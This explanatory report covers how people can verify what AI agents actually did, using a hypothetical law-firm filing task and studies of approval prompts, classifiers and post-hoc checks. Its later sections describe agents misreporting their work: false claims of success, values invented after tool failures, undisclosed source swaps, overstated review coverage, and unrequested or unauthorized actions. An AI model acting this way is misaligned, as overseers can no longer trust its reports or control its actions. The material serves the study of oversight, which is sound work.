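# Verification stages that let people confirm what an AI agent has done

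## What an agent does and where a check can be placed

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It may file a document with a court, send an email or change a customer's record. When it finishes, it normally writes a short message describing what it did. The model writes this message, but the work itself is a change in another system, and the two do not always match. A verification stage is a step after the work in which a person or another program checks the message against evidence and shows that evidence to whoever is responsible.

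In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) define an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change the state of its environment. When a model only produces text, a person decides whether to act on it, but an agent can act without that step. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control, and who owes them loyalty. An AI agent makes no such agreement and faces no penalty for exceeding its authority.

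*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes the usual agent as a language model in a control loop. The model receives a goal, calls tools, and continues until it decides it has finished. A *tool call* is a structured request to do one thing, such as emailing a given attachment to a given address. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and returns a result. An *executed action* is a tool call that has run, together with the change it made or failed to make. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of steps, calls and results, and the *report* is the agent's own statement of what it did.

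The change an agent makes happens in the *system of record*, the outside system whose state settles whether an action took effect, and not in the trace or the report. For a court filing, this is the docket, the court's official list of the papers in a case; for an email, it is the mail server. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. Salesforce, which sells business software, makes the same point about refunds. Someone who wanted to know whether a refund went through would open the billing system rather than reread the chat.

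### A brief, three emails and a deadline

A hypothetical law firm is defending a judgment on appeal against three parties, each with its own lawyer. On Tuesday, October 6, 2026, a lawyer at the firm asks an agent to file the firm's brief with the appeals court, serve it on the three opposing lawyers (formally deliver it, here by email), and enter the opponents' reply deadline in the firm's calendar. Under the federal rule, a reply brief is due within 21 days after service of the brief it answers (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *FRAP 31. Serving and Filing Briefs*).

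The agent files the brief, sends three emails, creates a calendar entry and reports that everything is done. But one email bounced because that lawyer has changed firms. The agent also counted 21 days from Friday, October 2, the date typed on the brief, instead of from October 6. As a result, the calendar shows October 23, but the right date is October 27, at least for the two lawyers who received the brief.

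### The run, step by step

When the lawyer gives the instruction, she knows what she wants, but the agent has not yet done any work to test. A check at this point can only be advice, which may affect how carefully the agent works. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which compares several places for a check, treats guidance in the opening prompt as the earliest.

The agent then plans to log in to the court's filing system, upload the brief, address the emails, and count the days. If the lawyer sees the plan, she can change any step before the agent carries it out. She might even catch the date error here, if the plan gives both the day the agent counted from and the day it reached.

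Approval is a person's permission for an action that has not yet run. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that match the amount of checking to the risk. They run read-only queries with little deliberation, while writes, deployments and payments trigger extra checks or wait for a person. Our lawyer can read the three addresses and hold the emails back, but she cannot tell from the addresses that one mailbox no longer works, because nobody has sent anything to it yet.

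During execution the calls run one by one, and some become hard to undo sooner than others. Anyone at the firm can change the calendar entry later, but nobody can count on recalling a sent email, and the firm would have to go back to the court to fix a mistake in the filed brief. The agent also sees only part of what is going on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that the relevant state can be hidden, delayed or already stale. In the case of the bounced email, the mail server accepts the message at 4:02 and the tool result reads "sent", but the bounce arrives at 4:09, when the agent has moved on to the calendar.

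Checks can also run during execution, but these have limits. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, sort checks by whether they come before, during or after execution. In a single study they cite, of agents handling transactions, a runtime check stopped 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, also found a small effect. Telling the agent which of its actions had failed lowered the share of failed episodes ending in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can also carry out every action properly and still fail the task.

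The verification stage begins when the agent tries to finish. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* describes one design in which a gate reopens the work at that point and prompts an inspection, and another in which a separate critic runs its own checks in the live working environment. In *StructAgent* (2026), a check runs when the planning model reports that the job is done. The model's own statements go into a timeline but cannot directly mark a milestone as reached. The law firm would verify the work by reading the docket, the mail server and the calendar, which would show the state of each at the moment of reading. By this stage, the firm can repair a mistake but not undo it. It can send the brief to a working address, but too late for the email to arrive on October 6.

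Confirmation is the lawyer's own judgment, after execution, that the actions took place and were the right ones. If she confirms without noticing the errors, the firm will plan around October 23, and an opponent will probably be the next person to notice them.

### Did it run, did it take effect, was it right?

"Is it done?" covers three separate questions, and a different kind of evidence settles each.

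The trace is the place to check whether an action ran. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives instructions for auditing agents and warns of a pattern in which the agent repeatedly drafts a text but never makes the call that would send it. A reviewer can catch this by looking for the tool call behind each claim. Here the trace contains one filing call, three send calls and one calendar call, which rules that pattern out. But a recorded success doesn't prove that the action was performed. *RECEIPT* (2026) distinguishes what a process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. It uses the term "false return" for a command that returns status 0, the conventional code for success, without performing the requested action.

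Whether an action had its effect has to be checked in the system of record, and the result depends on how much the checker tests. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success through a postcondition, a true-or-false test *C* on the state of the world *S′* after the call. The action succeeded if and only if *C(S′)* = 1, meaning that all the expected effects are complete and correct. For an invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. A checker that tests only whether the row exists will pass an invoice for the wrong amount. For the law firm, the postcondition of service is that all three lawyers received the right document. Counting messages in the "sent" folder is a much weaker test, and so is checking the mail server one minute after sending, because a bounce may not have come back yet.

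Sometimes the firm cannot read the system that holds the answer. In many federal courts the court's own filing system sends the notice that serves a paper on opposing counsel, so the bounce goes to the court and not to the firm. Courts handle these bounces differently:

- The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon tries to find a correct address and resend the notice. If it cannot reach the party, it records the failure on the docket and tells opposing counsel to serve a paper copy.
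- The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Notice bounce backs* announcement tells lawyers that staff no longer monitor bounces, because of their volume and staff reductions.
- The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California reports receiving hundreds of them a day.

The federal civil rule also does not make a court responsible for telling the filer that a transmission failed, according to the official committee note quoted in *Operational Impact Assessment of Amendments to Select Civil and Criminal Rules* (2018), by the District Clerks Advisory Group and AO Court Services Office. If a court does not report failures to filers, a check that finds no bounce in the firm's inbox should return "unknown" for delivery.

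"Served" is also a legal status, and the state of a mail server does not settle it alone. Under the rules of the U.S. Court of International Trade, a federal trial court, electronic service is complete on filing or sending, but it is not effective if the sender learns that the paper did not reach the person. If the appeals court in our example takes the same view, the third lawyer is not yet served once the firm knows the email bounced. That party could then argue that its 21 days have not begun, so the bounce would also change the answer to the deadline question.

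The hardest thing to settle from records is whether the action was the right one. The calendar call ran, and the entry exists exactly as the agent wrote it. Someone who checks the calendar will find October 23 and may conclude that the date is correct. To see the error, she has to know the correct date. A program can do the arithmetic part of working that out. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 6. Computing and Extending Time; Time for Motion Papers*, for example, excludes the day of the triggering event, counts every day after it including weekends, and moves a last day that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next working day. But choosing the triggering event takes legal judgment, and two lawyers might disagree about it because one email bounced.

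A check of what an agent changed can also show whether the change was right, but only to the extent that someone has written down the expected result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks by comparing the final database with the expected one. The comparison catches missing updates, duplicate records and changes to unrelated items. For 30 of the tasks, the database alone could not establish everything the task required, so the researchers had to add a separate judgment of the agent's final response.

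An agent may also complete its task and then do more than it was asked. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a linked support ticket. A check that looks only for the reply would pass all four. Logs on their own don't establish whether the extra action was authorized either. *Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that where compliance matters, people need to know whether each step was authorized, but software tracing tools record execution for debugging, not for authorization.

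For the law firm the answers come out as follows.

| Job | Did it run? (trace) | Did it take effect? (system of record) | Was it right? (lawyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the brief | Yes, one filing call | Yes, the brief is on the docket | Yes, if this is the final version |
| Serve three counsel | Yes, three send calls | For two; the third email bounced | No, one address was out of date |
| Calendar the deadline | Yes, one calendar call | Yes, an entry on October 23 | No, the count began on the wrong day |

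### Who gives the verdict, and who can examine it

Ways of checking an agent differ in who gives the verdict and in whether a person can examine what it is based on. These two differences are independent, so there are four combinations.

When the agent says only "all done", it has judged its own work and given the lawyer nothing to test. Agents that fail a task often send the same message.

An agent's verdict on its own work can still be open to inspection. Agents that work by typing commands often test their own results, and the output of those tests stays in the trace. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sorts such checks by what the output reveals, and counts a check as exposing an error even when the agent at first fails to notice it. A person reading the same output could notice the error. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose stored experience of a tool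 was out of date. Of 184 runs that made a change in the outdated way and did not read it back, 183 failed, while 94 of the 97 runs that made the same mistake and did read it back succeeded. The agents chose whether to read the change back, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the runs. Reading back also helps only with errors that show in the record. If the law firm's agent reread its calendar entry, it would find October 23 and no sign of an error.

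An independent verdict can be as opaque as the agent's own. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a language model judges whether an agent completed its task, and several of the prompts call for only true or false and a confidence between 0 and 1. A lawyer who receives "false, 0.8" has reason to worry but does not know whether to check the docket, the mail server or the calendar.

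The remaining combination is a check that is both independent and inspectable. The verifier in *AgentBetta* (2026) returns pass, fail or indeterminate with structured evidence, and uses tests that anyone can rerun when such tests exist. Afoud and Wu require the verdict to come from a component other than the one that did the work, and their design returns the evidence inspected with each answer or refusal. In their pilot, however, the same language model did the work and judged it in a separate call, so a separate component can be less independent than it sounds.

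For the law firm, a verifier of this kind might return three results. Filing passes, with a link to the docket entry. Service fails because only two of three deliveries succeeded, and the bounce message is attached. The deadline fails because October 23 is 21 days from the date on the brief, not from service. The correct date for the third party can't be determined until its lawyer has the brief. The firm's lawyer can open each result and disagree with any of them.

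## Approving an action beforehand and confirming it afterwards

A person approves an action before it runs and confirms it afterwards, so she judges different things at each stage. At approval, she sees a proposal, such as sending a brief to three addresses, and says yes or no. If she says no, the action should not run. At confirmation, she looks at evidence of a result and can answer yes, no or "I can't tell". Since the action has already happened, she uses her answer to decide whether to rely on the result or try to repair it.

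Sources use "confirm" in different ways. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a "user confirmation" that pauses the agent before it runs a function, which is a form of approval. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses "confirm at the end" for the dominant practice among agents at the time, in which the agent completes the whole task and the user inspects only the final result.

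Approving an action does not confirm that the agent did what was approved. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, and surveyed 115. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. The same person once refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with those refusals.

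### What each check can catch

The main advantage of approval is that it can prevent harm. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before acting. It uses a program that inspects each proposed action and the current state of the system, then allows or refuses the action. Refusing a valid action does little harm, because the agent can try again, whereas allowing a bad one may do damage that nobody notices. Later checks can miss such damage, because a software test passes if it does not cover the damaged part, and a person cannot audit everything a fast agent does. A person cannot carefully approve everything the agent proposes either. The check in *Look Before You Leap* avoids this problem because it is automatic and compares each action with a known target, whereas a lawyer deciding whether to let an email go out has to supply the target herself.

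A user who approves an action beforehand also sees only a description of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompting them, and in 31 the prompts did not tell them enough (some reports fall into both groups). Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that script contains.

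Confirming an action afterwards, unlike approving it beforehand, lets a person see what actually happened, but she may see it too late. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for software that runs agents, proposed that people evaluate the outcomes of an agent's actions instead of overseeing each step. To limit the risk, it relied on a way to undo actions and a limit on the damage they can do. If an email service offers no way to undo a deletion, the software could copy the message before deleting it. But a copy doesn't help once the wrong person has read a message. A check on a completed run is useful for auditing, as Dantas and colleagues point out, but it cannot prevent harm during the run.

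Some designs combine elements of prior approval and later confirmation. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a language model acts as the approver for a coding agent. It receives the command and a report of the effects the command had when it ran, and the software keeps the resulting state only if the approver allows it. The approver can therefore judge a real result and still reject it. This works as long as the software can discard the result, which is possible with changed files but not with an email already sent. The approver also has to consider delayed effects, such as a program that the command sets to run at the next startup.

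### Serving a brief and entering a date

Approval beforehand helps with serving the law firm's brief by email, which the firm cannot undo, while confirmation afterwards helps with the calendar entry, which it can easily correct.

Suppose the agent had attached an internal draft, with the firm's private comments, instead of the final brief. Approval is the better check for this mistake, because a lawyer who opens the attachment before approving the emails prevents the disclosure. If she finds out afterwards, she can ask the recipients to delete the file, but they may already have read it.

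Only confirmation afterwards can catch a bounced email, because the problem appears after the email is sent. The same task can also include a mistake that needs to be caught before the agent acts, so the service needs both approval and confirmation.

A wrong calendar entry does no harm until somebody acts on it. If the agent enters the opponents' deadline as October 23 and the lawyer changes it to October 27 the next morning, the firm has lost nothing. An approval prompt would have interrupted her and prevented very little. But if the firm tells its client on October 24 that the opponents have missed their deadline, correcting the calendar will not take that back. The lawyer therefore has to confirm the date before anyone relies on it. She also needs to see the day the agent counted from, because October 23 on its own looks correct.

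### Do people read what they approve?

Approval prevents harm only if the person reads the proposal attentively. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier worked at launch. It received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not talk it into approving an action. A fast first stage flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecked it. If the classifier blocked an action, the agent looked for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision went back to the user.

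Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, who worked in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was under test. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

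The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, and the other 110 got past both. This suggests that a person reviewing after the classifier would have stopped few additional commands.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing similar requests stop reading them. A third of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. But the drop from 17% to 5% does not quite isolate fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command,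 and those who saw it early were different people from those who saw it late.

Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve quickly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans plausibly get more attention because there are fewer of them and they contain more to judge, but the gap doesn't prove that people find more errors in them. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate may be largely right. Someone may also reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the person very little information.

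There are several reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human review. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own files. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in the same month. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often harder to recognize. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

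Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but auto mode was still optional, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model still graded the harm.

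The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions, with manual approval still available.

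The study measured approval but not confirmation, which is its biggest limitation for the design of verification stages. No tester had to examine the state of a system after a command had run, so the results don't show how many errors people would find in finished work. Other experiments have tested that directly.

### Writing the rules in advance

If people tire of prompts, one option is to let them decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to read the user's private messages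 and to buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

In one group, participants approved or denied every action. In another, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the last group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

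| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with written rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the group with the model was smaller and was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

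The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they often said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. In the simulated day, every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all those attempts without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, although they could not know which actions were coming.

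Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the help. The day was also simulated, so no real money or messages were at risk. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with written rules, but the result was similar among earlier recruits.

Even so, these participants stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Their prompts described each action in plain language, nobody saw more than 18, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw commands, and some had already answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that how well approval works depends heavily on what people see and how often they have to answer.

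The experiment ended with a confirmation step in which participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Comparing these answers with the earlier approvals could show how often people regret what they have approved, but Yan does not report the answers. The list also left out actions that had not run, so participants could not have used it to find the 11 required actions that their "never" rules had blocked. To catch missing work, a review also has to list what the agent was supposed to do.

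### Where the checking goes

When people approve fewer of an agent's steps, they may check less overall or check at another time. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the work moves to other stages: someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may touch, software has to record what it does, and someone has to check the result afterwards and repair any damage. They worry that this leaves users to find and prove errors when it is too late to stop them.

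Shi and DiFranzo support the argument with an audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty-seven clearly described traces or monitoring. Only six clearly showed a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described a checker independent of the agent, and two described a way to recover from mistakes. The audit covers what people publish about agents, not how much checking they do, and companies may have controls that they do not describe in public. The counts also depend on one person's classification of the documents.

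In Yan's experiment, written rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%. But after counting the time participants spent writing the rules, they saved only about 13 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, since people write the rules once. AWS makes a related point about standing permissions, where a reviewer approves a type of operation once and similar ones then go ahead. The reviewer uses judgment when granting the permission rather than each time the agent acts.

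When people have fewer prompts to answer, they can also have more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). At some of these companies, engineers receive finished pull requests to review, in one case after agents have worked overnight.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

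The argument goes too far if it means that the total amount of work stays the same. When a program approves thousands of harmless commands, nobody has to review most of them later, so the total falls. Necessary checks also sometimes go undone. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did, and 40.2% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring.

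Carefully reviewing the finished code does not necessarily make up for approving actions without close review, because an action can have effects that never appear in the code. For example, a finished program may look correct even if the agent sent a password to an outside service while writing it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how carefully they reviewed code and how closely they looked at actions before approving them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant.

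An agent's actions still need to be checked when a person stops supervising each step, but the checking may take less work or not get done. If the law firm stops approving its agent's emails, somebody still has to find out whether all three lawyers received the brief.

### Which actions need which check

Whether someone can undo an action is a good first consideration when deciding how much approval to require. AWS recommends letting agents read information freely, asking one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Shi and DiFranzo likewise argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more checking it should get beforehand.

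Reversibility alone does not determine which check to use. Approval beforehand is worth having when a mistake would be hard to undo and the person could recognize it from the proposal. Confirmation afterwards is worth having when the result may differ from the proposal, or when someone will rely on the result. Many important actions warrant both checks.

| Action | Check needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
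| Look up a public docket | Neither, as a rule | The lookup changes nothing and reveals nothing private |
| Read a client's confidential messages | Approval | The access itself may be the harm, and nobody can undo it |
| Enter a deadline in the calendar | Confirmation, before anyone relies on it | The firm can easily correct the entry |
| Serve a brief by email | Both | The firm cannot recall the email, and delivery may fail |
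| File a brief with the court | Both | A mistake means going back to the court, and the upload may fail |

Confidential messages are an exception to the idea that agents can read whatever they like. Reading them changes no records, but it may give the agent information that the client did not want it to have. A check afterwards can reveal this but cannot undo it.

The firm should also avoid asking for approval where it does little good. A prompt for each calendar entry takes only a few seconds, but it makes the lawyer more likely to approve the next one without reading it, and that one might be for the email with the wrong attachment. It would be better to ask her once about all three emails, while she has the brief open, and to leave the calendar for the check at the end.

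## When the agent's report differs from what it did

A check at the end of a task usually starts from the agent's report, so its design depends on the kinds of errors such reports contain. The most studied error is *false success*, in which the agent reports that it completed a task but the state of the outside system shows that it didn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed a reservation and processed a $686 refund, when the database has no record of this.

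An agent can also misunderstand the task but accurately report what it did. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied records of developers working with coding agents. In one session, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and called this pagination. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page, so this was probably not the feature they wanted. The law firm's calendar entry is a similar mistake, since the agent did enter a deadline.

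A third kind of error follows a failed tool call. In an example from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks up an account balance and gets back "#Zx!!" instead of a number. If it answers "The current balance is $4,182.30", it has invented the value.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked agents to answer questions from a file they could not open, and put a readable file with a similar name in the same folder. Many agents answered from the second file without mentioning the switch.

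A false or incomplete report is deliberate deception only if the agent recognizes the truth and misreports it anyway. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in agents, contains a case that comes close. An agent had not fixed faulty code, and its instructions warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood the defect but overstated how much it had completed.

### False reports without intent

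Guo and colleagues use the word "deception" broadly, and their definition does not refer to a motive. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the trace and *R* the report. The function *Φ* equals 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent achieved the goal, and 0 if it does not. An agent deceives, in their sense, when

*Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)*

This happens only when the report indicates success and the trace indicates failure. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same comparison but avoids the word "deception", because a mismatch is not evidence that the agent meant to mislead. It also counts a report as faithful if the agent used a substitute source and disclosed it.

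Sometimes the agent lacks information. When the law firm's agent reported that it had served all three lawyers, its latest information on the third email was a tool result that read "sent".

In other cases the agent could have found the problem but did not look. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. After the user complained, the agent discovered that its code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

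### Comparing claims with the state of the system

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured false success on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In both, a program checks the state of a simulated outside system to decide whether the agent succeeded, so the agent cannot pass just by claiming success.

On tau2-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers, and the benchmark compares the final state with the expected one. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. The study labeled these failures by searching the agents' closing messages for claims of success, such as "successfully", and admissions of failure, such as "unable". A hand check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

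AppWorld covers everyday tasks such as sending email and making payments. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so the study could compare this entry with the test results without having to interpret the agent's wording. The study excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded "success" when they finished.

| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
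| Tasks | Airline, retail and telecom customer service | Email, calendar, payments, music and shopping |
| Models | Eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Four older families, including GPT-4o |
| Failed runs studied | 1,730 | 1,879 |
| False success as a share of failures | 35.6% | 75.8% |
| Range across models | 13% to 79% | 67% to 89% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs. False success occurred in about 6% of all tau2-bench runs (616 of 9,876). Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%, but this range combines different tasks and model generations.

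Models that reason at length did not necessarily report their own work more accurately. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, had the highest rate on tau2-bench. Its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The possibility of a check may have discouraged false claims, but telecom was the only domain that allowed one, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

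### Why model judges missed false success

A company might ask a second language model to read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. The study tested this on tau2-bench with five models and five kinds of prompt. It measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. Giving the judge the full task specification did not improve on that result.

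Confident wording misled the judges. Whatever the real outcome, three of them rated runs in which the agent made confident claims as more complete than runs in which it admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

AppWorld agents write no closing message, so the judges there saw only the sequence of tool calls. According to the study, these judges treated long, complex sequences as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything. An agent could look through a user's payments many times, send nothing, and still appear to have worked on the task.

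The AppWorld scores are harder to interpret. The best was 0.54, but even a perfect judge might have scored about 0.5. Judges were rating whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was "no" for both groups being compared, false successes and honest failures. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 mean that it tended to rate false successes as more complete than honest failures.

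On tau2-bench, a simple program trained on the wording of past runs caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs the program flagged were false alarms.

Newer models can also do much better if they have the trace and know what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding agents' reports and traces, along with a guide to common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. When it had only a short request to find unfaithful claims instead of the guide, it found 60%. All these methods check the record of the run and not the outside system, so none could detect that an email had bounced if the trace didn't show it.

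### What agents do when a tool fails

Sethi and colleagues tested what agents report when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as an account balance or the stock of a product, and made the agent call a tool to look up each value. Every call failed, and the agent had no other way to find the value.

The main results cover 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer. The agent gave the wrong kind of response in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. It usually stated a value the tool had not provided, either making one up or presenting the unreadable text as the answer. Occasionally it gave no value and offered a false reason, such as having no access to account balances.

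The rate depended most on whether the tool signaled the failure. With a prompt like the ones companies use, it was zero when the tool returned an error and 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value. It was 23.3% for corrupted values but only 3.5% when the response broke off before the value, perhaps because the gap was easier to see.

One added instruction reduced the rate of the problem from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the agent to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and it listed what counted as a failure. Telling the agent to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

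But an error message does not always lead to an honest report. Guo and colleagues' broken tools also returned error messages, yet in the simplest test, where the agent could not open the file, the eleven models failed to report the problem in 27.5% to 97.5% of cases. One likely reason is that these agents could produce an answer in other ways, by searching the web or by guessing on multiple-choice questions. In Sethi and colleagues' test, only the tool could supply the value.

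The two studies also used different models, and most of Sethi and colleagues' results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simulated tools. Their added instruction takes so little effort to include that it is worth using anyway, but a company should test it with its own tools. For example, if a law firm's agent searches a docket and gets an empty list marked "ok", it needs some way to distinguish a docket with no new entries from a failed search.

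### Overclaiming when nothing is broken

An agent *overclaims* if it reports work that its own records show it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review collections of 100 or more files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The agents' tools worked, the tasks were feasible, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to lie.

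A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in any tool result, which is a lenient test. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had opened.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs and did not mention the gap in another 213, together 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. In the other 152, it admitted that it had not covered everything.

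The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs but never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54. A checker that tested only the report's statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports, because they contain no false claim about coverage.

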